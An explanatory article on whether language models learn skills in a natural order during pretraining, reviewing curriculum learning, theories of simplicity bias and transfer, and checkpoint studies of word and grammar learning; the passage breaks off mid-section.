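# The order in which language models learn during pretraining, and whether learning in one domain helps another

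## Three claims about curricula in pretraining

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, from a very large body of text. Developers normally present the text in random order, but researchers who test models partway through pretraining have often reported that simple abilities appear before advanced ones, as they do in a school curriculum. The comparison suggests three separate claims: abilities have a natural order, developers should put the text in order, and learning from one kind of text helps with another.

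### How pretraining works

Models read and predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the fragment "so long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "that" 0.08. During pretraining the right answer is always at hand, because it is simply the next token of the text. Their chapter *Large Language Models* defines the loss, the measure of the model's error, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

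$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{correct next token})$$

If the text continues with "all", the loss is 0.82 (in natural logarithms); if it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, then shifts the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, a little in the direction that lowers the average. Nobody labels the text with the skills it exercises. But a model that gives "2" a high probability after "The square root of 4 is" has a lower loss than one that does not, so the model learns some arithmetic by learning to predict text.

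Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on over 15 trillion tokens of text. Most pretraining text comes from the web, and developers add more carefully chosen sources such as Wikipedia and books. A domain is one kind of text (web pages, code, mathematics, a single language), and the data mixture is the share of the tokens that each domain supplies. Developers then shuffle the text, so if code makes up 10% of the mixture, it makes up about 10% of the first billion tokens and about 10% of the last. No part of a shuffled run is therefore easier or harder than the rest.

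Training usually goes through the text once because, according to Elgaar and Amiri's *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), repeating old text is inefficient while new text is abundant. Each passage therefore has only one chance to affect the model, which is why its position might matter. Not every source gets exactly one pass, though. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) sets a separate number of passes for each source, with zero for those left out.

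The learning rate sets how far each correction moves the weights. It rises during a short warm-up and falls towards the end, either along a smooth curve or after a long constant stretch. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil-first model, reports a schedule of the second kind, with 43.5 billion tokens at a constant rate and then 6.5 billion while the rate fell. Many developers also switch to a smaller, more valuable dataset late in the run, which is called mid-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) set aside 100 billion tokens for it. In the Agaram run, the loss dropped when the decay began, but the learning rate, the data mixture and the length of the training passages all changed at that point, so their separate effects can't be determined from the loss curve. The same problem arises whenever someone wants to credit an improvement to the order of the data.

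Researchers track a model's progress using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. They often use the models from *Pythia* (2023), a family built for research. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports that these models were trained for 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of text per step. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, that is about 300 billion tokens. Public checkpoints are available for every 1,000 steps, or roughly every 2 billion tokens, with ten more from the first 512 steps, when the model changes fastest.

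A researcher then gives each checkpoint the same test, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions with known answers. MMLU, for example, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from medicine to law. A model that has only been pretrained hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so the researcher often puts a few solved questions before the real one to show the form of an answer. Plotting accuracy against tokens gives a learning curve, and the emergence time of an ability is the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a chosen threshold. Emergence time therefore depends on the threshold. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, an ability whose accuracy rises slowly from 25% to 60% over the whole run emerges early with a threshold of 30% and late with one of 50%.

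### Where the curriculum idea came from

The idea is much older than large language models. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". When trained on the full language from the start, the network failed, even on its own training sentences. Elman then split the training into five phases. The first had 10,000 simple sentences, the next had 7,500 simple and 2,500 complex ones, and so on until the last had only complex ones. The network then succeeded. It also succeeded on the full language when Elman wiped its memory after every third or fourth word and lengthened this interval in each phase, so that at first it could not process long sentences whole. Elman argued that simple sentences carry most of the basic distinctions (noun or verb, singular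 or plural) without the long-distance links, so early learning rules out many false solutions. He called this "starting small" and knew it could backfire. A network learning the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, needs all four input patterns from the start. If the both-true case comes late, the network learns plain "or" and cannot unlearn it.

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) turned the idea into a general method. It defines a curriculum as a series of training distributions $Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)P(z)$, where $P$ is the full training distribution, $W_\lambda(z)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 on example $z$, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. The weights may only rise, all of them reach 1 at the end, and the variety of the examples (the entropy of $Q_\lambda$) must grow. Easy examples therefore come first and remain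 in the training distribution as harder ones are added. In one experiment, a network learned to classify squares, circles and equilateral triangles before it moved on to rectangles, ellipses and triangles of any shape. It did best when the easy shapes took up half of the training time, and a network trained on both sets together throughout did worse. In another experiment, a small language model trained on Wikipedia with the 5,000 most frequent words, then with 10,000, and so on up to 20,000. The average logarithm of the correct word's rank among the model's guesses was 2.78, against 2.83 without the curriculum. The difference is statistically significant but small, about rank 16 against rank 17 if the logarithms are natural. The model went through Wikipedia several times, whereas a single pass sorted from easy to hard would not meet the 2009 definition, because the easy text is gone by the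 end.

### The three claims and why they are independent

Applied to pretraining, the school comparison contains three claims:

1. The sequence claim: abilities appear in a regular order, from basic to advanced, although nobody has put the data in order. Such an order is an implicit curriculum.
2. The curriculum claim: a model turns out better if developers put the data in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard.
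3. The transfer claim: training on one domain, such as code, improves ability in another, such as mathematics.

None of the three claims implies another, as simple arithmetic shows. *The Fine Line* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) asserted both the sequence claim and the transfer claim based on checkpoint curves, and much later discussion also treats them as one claim. The two are easy to confuse, and even Bengio and colleagues described a curriculum as a special form of transfer, in which the early tasks guide the learner towards the final one.

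Suppose a model needs 10,000 examples to master skill A and another 10,000 to master skill B, and learning one doesn't help it learn the other. The training text has 2 billion tokens. One half contains 2 million examples of A and the other half contains 20,000 examples of B, so A is 100 times as common.

| Training run | A mastered after | B mastered after |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves shuffled together | 10 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
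| A's half first, then B's half | 5 million tokens | 1.5 billion tokens |
| B's half alone | never | 0.5 billion tokens |

The sequence claim holds, since the model learns A long before B in the shuffled run, and so will every model trained on similar text. The curriculum claim fails because training on A's half first produces the same two skills and delays B by half a billion tokens. The transfer claim also fails, since learning B takes 10,000 examples of B whether or not the model has seen A. Someone who looked only at the shuffled run's learning curves might well conclude that A was the foundation for B, because A rises first.

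Now suppose that learning A does help with B, so that a model that has mastered A needs only 2,000 examples of B. The shuffled run then learns B after about 200 million tokens instead of 1 billion. Even with this much transfer, teaching A first gains almost nothing, because the shuffled run learns A after 10 million tokens, when it has seen only 100 examples of B. If B were the common skill and A the rare one, the model would learn the advanced skill, B, before the basic one, and A would come too late to help, even though the potential for transfer is the same.

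The order of training data can improve a model's test score even when skills don't build on each other. Suppose a model retains 60% of the facts from the first half of its training and 90% of those from the second half, and the test covers only facts from an encyclopedia. Shuffling the training data gives a score of 75%, while moving the encyclopedia into the second half gives 90%. This improvement doesn't require any fact to be more basic than the others or to make them easier to learn.

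Experiments in the 1990s had already supported the sequence claim but not the curriculum claim. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to repeat Elman's result with similar networks and somewhat richer grammars, in 240 training runs. Their networks learned well from the full language. Starting with simple sentences gave worse results overall and no advantage on any of the six kinds of grammar in the main experiment. It clearly helped only in an extreme case, where the final corpus contained only complex sentences and there were no dependencies between a main clause and the clause embedded in it. When they copied Elman's training settings as closely as they could, starting with the full language still worked better. Rohde and Plaut argued that the networks learn simple, short-range patterns first and build up to longer ones on their own, and that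 simplified input may only lead them into habits they later have to undo.

### What evidence each claim needs

Testing the sequence claim requires running the same tests on many checkpoints of several models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training. If two abilities appear between the same two checkpoints, researchers can't tell which came first. All the *Pythia* models were trained on the same data in the same order, so a researcher can link any checkpoint to the exact text before it. But this also makes agreement among them weaker evidence of a general sequence than agreement between models trained on different mixtures. For that comparison, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* includes Amber, trained mostly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on a mixture with much more code. Even good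 measurements of this kind establish only the order of learning, not its cause, as the example of A and B shows.

Testing the curriculum claim requires training the model again on the same text in a different order, with the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule. Elgaar and Amiri did this with a fixed set of passages, which they either shuffled or sorted by linguistic scores such as word frequency. Sorting by word frequency also moved text from GitHub, a site for program code, towards the start of training and much ordinary web text towards the end, so their runs differed in when the model saw each domain as well as in the order of difficulty.

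To test transfer, researchers add or remove one domain and measure an ability that belongs to another. The difficulty is deciding what, if anything, should replace the removed data. If a run has 100 billion tokens, 20 billion of them code, a researcher can drop the code and train on the remaining 80 billion. Comparing the two runs shows what the code added on top of everything else. The researcher can instead replace the code with 20 billion tokens of other text. This fixed-budget comparison shows whether code was a better use of those tokens than the replacement. Code could easily improve the measured ability in the first comparison but do no better than the replacement text in the second.

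All of these experiments depend on knowing what a model was trained on, which developers seldom disclose in enough detail. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 open-weight model releases against a fixed set of disclosure criteria, and only three met the criterion for the domain composition of the training text. The evidence therefore comes mostly from a few well-documented open model families and from models that researchers train themselves. These models are small by current standards. The largest in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* has 13 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

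## Theories of why simpler things are learned first

Rohde and Plaut's networks learned short-range patterns before long-range ones, even though nobody had sorted the training sentences from simple to complex. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Networks trained by gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections to the weights, usually fit simple functions before complex ones. The four mathematical accounts of this bias below differ in what counts as simple and in whether learning simple functions makes complex ones easier to learn.

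Learning a simple feature first does not always lead a network to learn more complex ones later. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes tests on data in which one simple feature and several complex ones were each enough to give the right answer. The networks still classified perfectly when all the complex features were scrambled, but did no better than chance when only the simple one was. They had learned the simple feature and never went on to learn the others.

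### Strong patterns first: deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the whole course of training for a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity between them. Such a network can represent only linear functions, which a single layer could also represent, but its training is still complicated because the update to each layer depends on the current weights of the other.

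If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the network can learn only the correlations between inputs and outputs. Singular value decomposition splits these correlations into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$. In one simulation, the network learned the features of 32 items placed at the ends of a branching tree. The division between the two main branches involves all 32 items and produces a strong pattern, while the difference between two neighbouring items produces a weak one.

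Take a single pattern, and let $a$ and $b$ be its weights in the first and second layers. The network's version of the pattern is the product $u = ab$, and the correct value is $s$. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so when both are small, both grow slowly. If they start out equal, the two equations combine into one:

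$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u).$$

At first $u$ is tiny and grows exponentially at a rate of $2s/\tau$. It levels off as it nears $s$, which makes an S-shaped curve. The time it takes to get from $u_0$ to $u_f$ is

$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\left[\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0} + \ln\frac{u_f}{s-u_f}\right].$$

The sum in brackets hardly changes with $s$, so the learning time is roughly proportional to $1/s$. Suppose two patterns have strengths 3 and 1, both start at 0.001, and each counts as learned at 90% of its full strength. The strong pattern takes $10.2/6 = 1.7$ units of $\tau$ and the weak one takes $9.1/2 = 4.6$. The ratio is 2.7, and it gets closer to 3 as the starting weights shrink. When the network has learned the strong pattern, the weak one has reached only 3% of its full strength.

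This order depends on the second layer, because it comes from multiplying small weights together. With one layer, the equation would be $\tau\, dw/dt = s - w$, and starting from zero, every pattern, strong or weak, would reach 90% of its strength after a time of $2.3\tau$.

The equation for each pattern doesn't involve any other pattern. Removing the strong pattern from the data therefore wouldn't delay learning the weak one, so this account predicts an order of learning but no transfer between patterns. The patterns are fully independent only if training begins at a special starting point where they don't overlap. From random starting weights they compete, which delays learning somewhat. A nonlinear network trained on the same task followed similar curves, but Saxe and colleagues thought the similarity probably depended on the task.

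Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extended the idea to other kinds of network in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss, and training becomes very slow near one. They proved that any zero-gradient point of a narrow network is also a zero-gradient point of a wider one, for instance with the extra units left at zero. Under certain conditions, training therefore moves from saddle to saddle. The network behaves for a while as if it had only one unit and the loss stalls, then a second unit grows and the loss drops, and the pattern repeats with further units. On this account, a simple function is one that needs few units. For attention, the part of a language model that carries information from one position in the text to another, the units are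 attention heads.

The reason one unit grows before the others depends on the architecture. In linear networks, it is that some patterns in the data are stronger than others. In a simplified attention layer, it is chance, because growth there resembles the equation $dv/dt = v^2$, in which a small head start becomes a large lead. Under this equation, two units that start at 0.02 and 0.01 reach 1 and about 0.02 at time 49. When Zhang and colleagues made all the patterns equally strong, the linear network's intermediate plateaus disappeared but the attention layer's remained. A staircase-shaped learning curve therefore does not prove that the data contain easy and hard parts.

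Large random starting weights weaken or remove the stages, and networks with some common nonlinear functions probably don't have them in general. The analysis of training also covers only two-layer networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied deeper networks in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, but only the escape from the first saddle. They found that the best direction for that escape is dominated by a single pattern in each of the deeper layers. Nobody has shown which layers of a full transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, would take on new units at each stage.

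### Common skills first: the quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, started from a puzzle about large models. Average loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, yet particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. They proposed that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and a well-trained network acquires the most useful first. The frequency of use follows a power law, so that the $k$-th quantum helps on a share of the tokens

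$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it applies, the excess loss (the part that further learning could remove) of a model with the first $n$ quanta is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If the model also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the number of training tokens it needs to learn the $k$-th quantum is proportional to $1/p_k$.

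With $\alpha = 0.5$, frequency falls as $k^{-1.5}$, so the 100th skill is $100^{1.5} = 1{,}000$ times rarer than the first and needs 1,000 times as many tokens.

| Skills learned | Tokens needed (first skill = 1) | Excess loss left | Drop due to the latest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 38 points |
| 10 | 32 | 24% | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 7.6% | 0.04 points |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 2.4% | 0.001 points |

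Between the last two rows, the model learns 900 skills, each of which changes the total by at most 0.04 points. The loss curve therefore looks smooth, even though the model learns each skill in a single jump.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to check that this can happen. In each of its 500 tasks, the network had to say whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. Extra bits identified the task, and the tasks' frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order from the most to the least frequent task, while the average loss fell smoothly.

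The evidence from real language models is much weaker. On Pythia models of different sizes, some tokens showed one sharp drop in loss as the models grew, but most improved at several sizes. That would fit the theory if most tokens depend on several quanta, but it would fit gradual learning equally well. The same study also sorted 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well into clusters that seemed to use the same skill. The cluster sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2, against an expected 1.08. Later results are mixed on whether learning happens in jumps. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) traces the smooth curve to separate learning events for individual tokens, whereas in the model from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

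The quanta are independent, so here too the order of learning doesn't imply that one skill helps with another. Removing the first skill from the training text would not change when the 100th was learned, as long as the number of examples of the 100th stayed the same. Michaud and colleagues listed this independence among the model's limitations and suggested that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the model to training runs that repeat the same text, where the extra passes supply no new rare skills.

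The first two accounts are compatible. *Position* (2025) discusses a layered linear model with one ready-made function for each skill, in which the skill's frequency corresponds to the pattern's strength. But frequency alone seems to predict the wrong timing. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. A rival "domino" model has the loss falling as fast with steps as with parameters, which looks closer to published results. The number of learned skills would then grow in proportion to training time, and rare skills would be learned much sooner than their frequency suggests. For example, the 100th skill would take 100 times as long as the first instead of 1,000 times.

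### Small steps first: staircase functions

In the third account the simple parts really do help. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied networks whose inputs are random bits, each +1 or −1. One target was a sum in which every term extends the one before:

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$$

The other target was the longest term by itself.

A lone product such as $x_1x_2x_3$ is hard to learn because no single bit or pair of bits helps predict it. Whether $x_1$ is +1 or −1, for example, the product is +1 half of the time and −1 the other half. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits has no lower loss than one that has found none, so gradient descent gets almost no guidance until the network combines all three. With 30 inputs, there are 4,060 possible sets of three bits and about 30 million possible sets of ten.

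The sum is different because it also includes $x_1$ as a separate term, which the network can detect immediately. The network can then learn from $x_1x_2$. Since $x_1$ squared is always 1, multiplying $x_1x_2$ by $x_1$ leaves $x_2$, which is now as easy to detect as $x_1$ was. The third bit follows in the same way. With 30 inputs and terms of up to ten bits, a five-layer network learned the sum almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length. The same network with the same settings made no progress when trained on only the product of ten bits.

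The training examples came in random order, and every label included all the terms. The network needed the data to include the simple terms, but nobody had to present them first.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this into a general measure. Arrange the terms of the target so that each brings in as few new variables as possible. The largest number of new variables in any one step is the function's leap, $L$. With $d$ inputs, they conjecture that training takes about $d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps, each on a fresh example. For 100 inputs, leaving out constants and logarithms, that gives:

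| Target | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 1 | 100 |
| $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 2 | 100 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 10,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

Adding the single term $x_1x_2$ to the last target cuts the training time by a factor of 10,000. After learning one term, the network stays near a saddle point for a time that depends on the size of the next leap. This account therefore also produces plateaus, but here they come from the structure of the task.

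The general formula is a conjecture. The proof covers only two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with normally distributed inputs and a particular class of targets. The 2021 theorem also requires layer-by-layer training, and units that square their input. Both results assume that the inputs are independent of each other, but the words in a sentence depend strongly on each other.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) comes closer to language models, with theorems and experiments on transformers that must apply several functions one after another. A transformer trained only on chains of four functions failed to learn them. It succeeded when trained on a uniform mixture of chains of one, two and four functions, so it needed easier examples but did not need to see them first. In another experiment, a five-layer transformer trained in stages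 on chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and finally 16 functions learned the longest chains perfectly.

### When putting easy examples first provably helps

The order of the training data also matters in some cases, and the proofs concern parities. The parity of $k$ bits out of $d$ is the single product described in the last section. When $k$ is large, gradient descent practically cannot learn it from random inputs. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) shows that it becomes learnable if training starts with inputs that are mostly +1.

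Let $\mu$ be the average value of a bit, which is 0 for balanced inputs and close to 1 when most bits are +1. The covariance between the answer and one of the relevant bits is

$$\mu^{k-1} - \mu^{k+1},$$

and for an irrelevant bit it is zero. With balanced inputs both are zero (for $k$ above 1), so nothing separates the relevant bits from the others. For a parity of 20 bits in which each bit is +1 with probability 39/40, $\mu$ is 0.95 and the covariance is about 0.04. That is small, but a network can pick it up.

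The curriculum has two stages. The network trains first on biased inputs to identify the relevant bits, then on balanced inputs to learn the function on all inputs. The second stage is needed because a network trained only on biased inputs reaches zero training loss but makes many mistakes on balanced inputs, having seen hardly any strings with many −1s. Cornacchia and Mossel proved that the computation required by this curriculum grows as a fixed power of $d$, for any even $k$. Without a curriculum, the power grows with $k$.

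The proof assumes a two-layer network trained one layer at a time and access to labelled examples with any chosen bias. The second assumption makes the comparison an unfair test of order, because the curriculum run uses data that the other run doesn't.

*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) removed this flaw by giving both runs the same dataset. A tiny share of the examples have mostly +1 inputs, which makes them easy, and the rest have a balanced mix of +1 and −1. If the easy share is below $1/d^4$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, training on the easy examples first takes about $d$ steps, while training in random order takes at least about $d^2$. With 100 inputs, again ignoring constants, the first takes about 100 steps and the second at least 10,000.

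The proof of the curriculum claim holds under conditions very different from pretraining. With 100 inputs, fewer than one example in 100 million is easy. The lower bound applies to a version of gradient descent with added noise and to parities of at least six bits. It also requires batches whose size is on the order of the inverse square of the share of easy examples, which here is $10^{16}$ examples. The positive result uses a special loss function and layer-by-layer training. In experiments, a curriculum also helped in a broader range of settings.

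The proof depends on the easy examples being extremely rare. In a shuffled batch, they contribute almost nothing to the average correction, so their signal is lost. In the transformer experiment, each chain length had an equal share of the mixture, so no signal was lost and shuffling did no harm. An explicit curriculum should therefore help mainly when the useful simple material is scarce, because a model would otherwise encounter it too late.

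Cornacchia and Mossel also constructed a task for which such a curriculum is useless. The answer is the parity of one set of bits when the input has few +1s, and the parity of a different set when it has many. Training on the first kind of input gives no information about the second set, so the easy examples don't help with the hard ones. For any fixed number of stages, some task of this type can't be learned with the curriculum.

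### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, worked out what earlier measurements of loss imply for skills, without modeling the training process. In those measurements, the excess loss roughly halves when the model and dataset both grow tenfold.

In their framework, each piece of text requires $k$ skills, drawn at random from a long list. For instance, understanding a sentence about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" requires working out who "they" are, understanding cause and knowing something about demonstrations. Multiple-choice questions test the model's understanding of a text, and the theory assumes that the loss on these questions closely tracks the excess loss on ordinary prediction. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on texts that need the skill.

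Suppose the model fails on 10% of texts. Nobody knows whether these failures are concentrated in a few skills or spread over all of them. But because each text draws its skills at random, the theory's formula can limit the error rate of most skills even in the worst case. With eight skills per text, at least 80% of skills are guaranteed to have an error rate of at most 31%. With sixteen skills per text, that limit falls to 24%. At equal loss, then, complex text should teach skills better than simple text, so this result gives little support for starting training with simple text.

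The argument extends to combinations of skills by joining texts in pairs and counting a pair as failed if the model fails on either text. The failure rate for pairs is then at most twice the rate for single texts. If the model improves until it fails on only 5% of texts, it fails on at most 10% of pairs, and the earlier guarantee now holds for pairs of skills. Halving the failure rate again extends the guarantee to groups of four. By this argument, a tenfold increase in scale makes the model as good with pairs of skills as it was with single skills, and a thousandfold increase does the same for groups of eight. Arora and Goyal give the example of 10,000 skills and a model that handles them well one at a time after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would handle most groups of eight, although there are about $10^{32}$ such groups and it can't have seen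 more than a tiny fraction of them.

The theory predicts that models learn single skills first, then pairs, then larger groups, and that they learn groups of frequent skills before groups of rarer ones. The argument uses only the loss, so it should apply to two checkpoints of one run as well as to two models, provided the later checkpoint has half the excess loss of the earlier one.

Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't explain how the model does any of this. It starts from the measured fall in loss, which already includes success on combinations of skills the model has never seen, and converts that success into statements about skills. Its guarantees weaken if real texts don't mix skills at random. The theory allows separate clusters of text, such as code and mathematics, to share the same skills, but Arora and Goyal say it can't predict how fast the loss falls within each cluster, so it doesn't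 settle whether code helps with mathematics. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) instead makes the hierarchy explicit, with models acquiring advanced skills from concepts and more basic skills rather than directly from text.

### Frequency or dependency

A regular order of learning can have two different causes. In the quantization model, common skills are learned first because they are more frequent, and learning them doesn't help the model learn rare ones. With staircase functions, the simple skill is learned first because the model needs it to find the complex one. Deep linear networks are like the quantization model, except that the order depends on strength instead of frequency. Arora and Goyal's theory is compatible with either cause.

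The two explanations are very hard to tell apart in ordinary text, because the parts of a skill are nearly always more common than the whole. For example, a passage with a long division in it also contains subtractions, but plenty of passages contain subtractions and no long division. Both explanations therefore predict that models learn the parts first. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found that composite tasks mostly emerge after their components, and *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* found that models learn tokens later when predicting them requires a longer stretch of context. Neither finding is evidence for one explanation over the other.

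An experiment could distinguish frequency from dependency by removing the simple skill from the training data while keeping the number of examples of the complex one fixed. In the earlier example with skills A and B, this would mean replacing every example of A with unrelated text. If frequency determines the order, the model would learn B at the same point as before. If B depends on A, the model would learn B after 1 billion tokens instead of about 200 million, or never learn it if B resembles a product of ten bits.

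Another option is to reverse the frequencies, so that the complex skill becomes common and the simple one rare. If frequency alone determines the order, the model should then learn the complex skill first. Existing models trained on different data mixtures allow a similar test, because an order that stays the same despite large changes in the skills' frequencies can't be due to frequency alone. The timing of skills in a single run is much weaker evidence, because a rare skill can appear soon after a common one without depending on it. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that such domino effects can come from an imbalance between tasks as well as from composition.

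Both mechanisms could easily operate in the same model, and none of the proofs settles the matter for a transformer trained on text. The staircase and parity results describe products of independent bits, but natural skills rarely have parts that are useless on their own. Knowing half of a grammatical rule already improves some predictions, so real tasks may have few large leaps and less need for intermediate steps. The transformer experiments on chains of functions use the right architecture but artificial data. Michaud and colleagues did examine models trained on ordinary text, but their measurements concern how often a model uses each skill and don't show whether learning one skill speeds up learning another.

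## What checkpoints show about words, grammar and internal mechanisms

Researchers have more evidence about the order of learning for single words than for any other ability, because every word of ordinary text can be used to test a language model. They give each checkpoint the same sentences and record the probability it assigns to the correct word at each position.

### From word frequencies to longer patterns

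An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and counting n-grams in a large text is an old way to predict the next word. Consider the last word of "She poured the hot coffee into the cup". A unigram model uses only the share of all words that are "cup". A bigram model uses the previous word too, by counting how often "cup" follows "the". A 5-gram model counts how often "cup" follows "hot coffee into the". In a made-up example, the three models might give "cup" probabilities of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3, which are losses of 9.2, 7.6 and 1.1.

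*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared such counts with the predictions of over 1,400 checkpoints on more than 110,000 tokens of English. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but some used Mamba or RWKV, which replace attention with a running summary of the text so far. In every model, the predictions first resembled word frequencies, then bigram counts, and so on up to 5-grams. As the match with longer n-grams improved, the match with shorter ones got worse, especially in large models.

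Michaelov and colleagues then tested how well three simple heuristics together account for a model's predictions. The heuristics are a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it ("cup" is close to "coffee" and "poured"). They used a linear regression on these three numbers to estimate the log probability the model gives each word. The weights on frequency and similarity rise first. Then the weight on frequency falls while the weight on 5-gram probability rises, and finally all three weights level off.

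The three heuristics explain at most 86% to 98% of the variance in a model's log-probabilities, depending on the model. The fit peaks when the predictions follow word frequency most closely, and a model at that stage is still very poor. The fit then drops sharply, most of all in the largest models, although it stays above 50%. The large models start to outperform the small ones on benchmarks during the same period, so the unexplained part probably includes much of what makes a model useful. Word sequences that were common in the past are likely to recur, so any good model's predictions will correlate with 5-gram counts, and even the explained part isn't necessarily produced by counting.

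The quantization model would predict this order even if learning short patterns didn't help a language model learn long ones, because "the" appears millions of times in the training data but "hot coffee into the" appears perhaps a few hundred times.

### How single tokens are learned and forgotten

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) followed a million individual tokens through 222 checkpoints in each of five training runs of a 124-million-parameter model. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their passages contained the phrase "of the first". The models produced mostly coherent sentences by step 10,000 and could write several in a row by step 1,000,000, after 33 billion tokens of training.

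The loss on a single token often falls, rises and falls again. Chang and colleagues call a lasting rise forgetting, but they note that the model's predictions may still have improved overall. Models learn frequent tokens earlier and forget them less, and they forget tokens with a high 5-gram probability even less than the tokens' frequency would suggest. Models never learn some rare continuations, but measures of learning time can make these seem to be among the first things learned, because their loss is lowest in the word-frequency phase and only gets worse after that.

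The five runs started from different random weights and went through the text in different orders, but their learning curves were very similar. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other curves. Chang and colleagues concluded that some learning depends on earlier learning. If the loss on a token drops suddenly at the same point in every run, the cause must be an earlier change in the model, not the passage it has just processed, which differs between runs.

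That seems right, but the change doesn't have to involve another skill. In the deep linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, the network learns each pattern along its own S-shaped curve, so a sudden drop would repeat across runs even if the network had learned nothing else.

### Grammar, and the comparison with children

*Probing Across Time* (Liu et al., 2021) was one of the first studies to follow broader kinds of knowledge through pretraining. It trained RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words, and tested its checkpoints with probes. A probe is a test of the model's internal state, often a small classifier that predicts from that state whether, for example, a word is a noun. RoBERTa acquired syntax early, but its factual knowledge and reasoning developed later and less stably.

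Later work on models that predict the next token found less of a gap between grammar and meaning. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) used probes on fifty Pythia-style runs for seven tasks, from parts of speech to the topic of a text. Scores on both grammatical and semantic tasks began to rise around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens), and most levelled off around step 10,000. The probes did not cover reasoning, so these results don't contradict the late part of the RoBERTa result. Probes can also detect information that may not yet affect a model's output. At step 1,000, the models still did poorly on a test of gender agreement, although the probes could already extract a good deal of grammatical information.

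Children also learn language in a fairly regular order. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) compares them with language models on 611 words from a questionnaire on which parents report the words their child says. A word's age of acquisition in children is the age at which half of them say it. For a model, Chang and Bergen used the training step at which the average loss on the word was halfway between chance and its best value. They tested two transformers and two models of an older, recurrent type.

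Frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in the models' learning times, but only about 1% in children. Other properties had quite different effects too:

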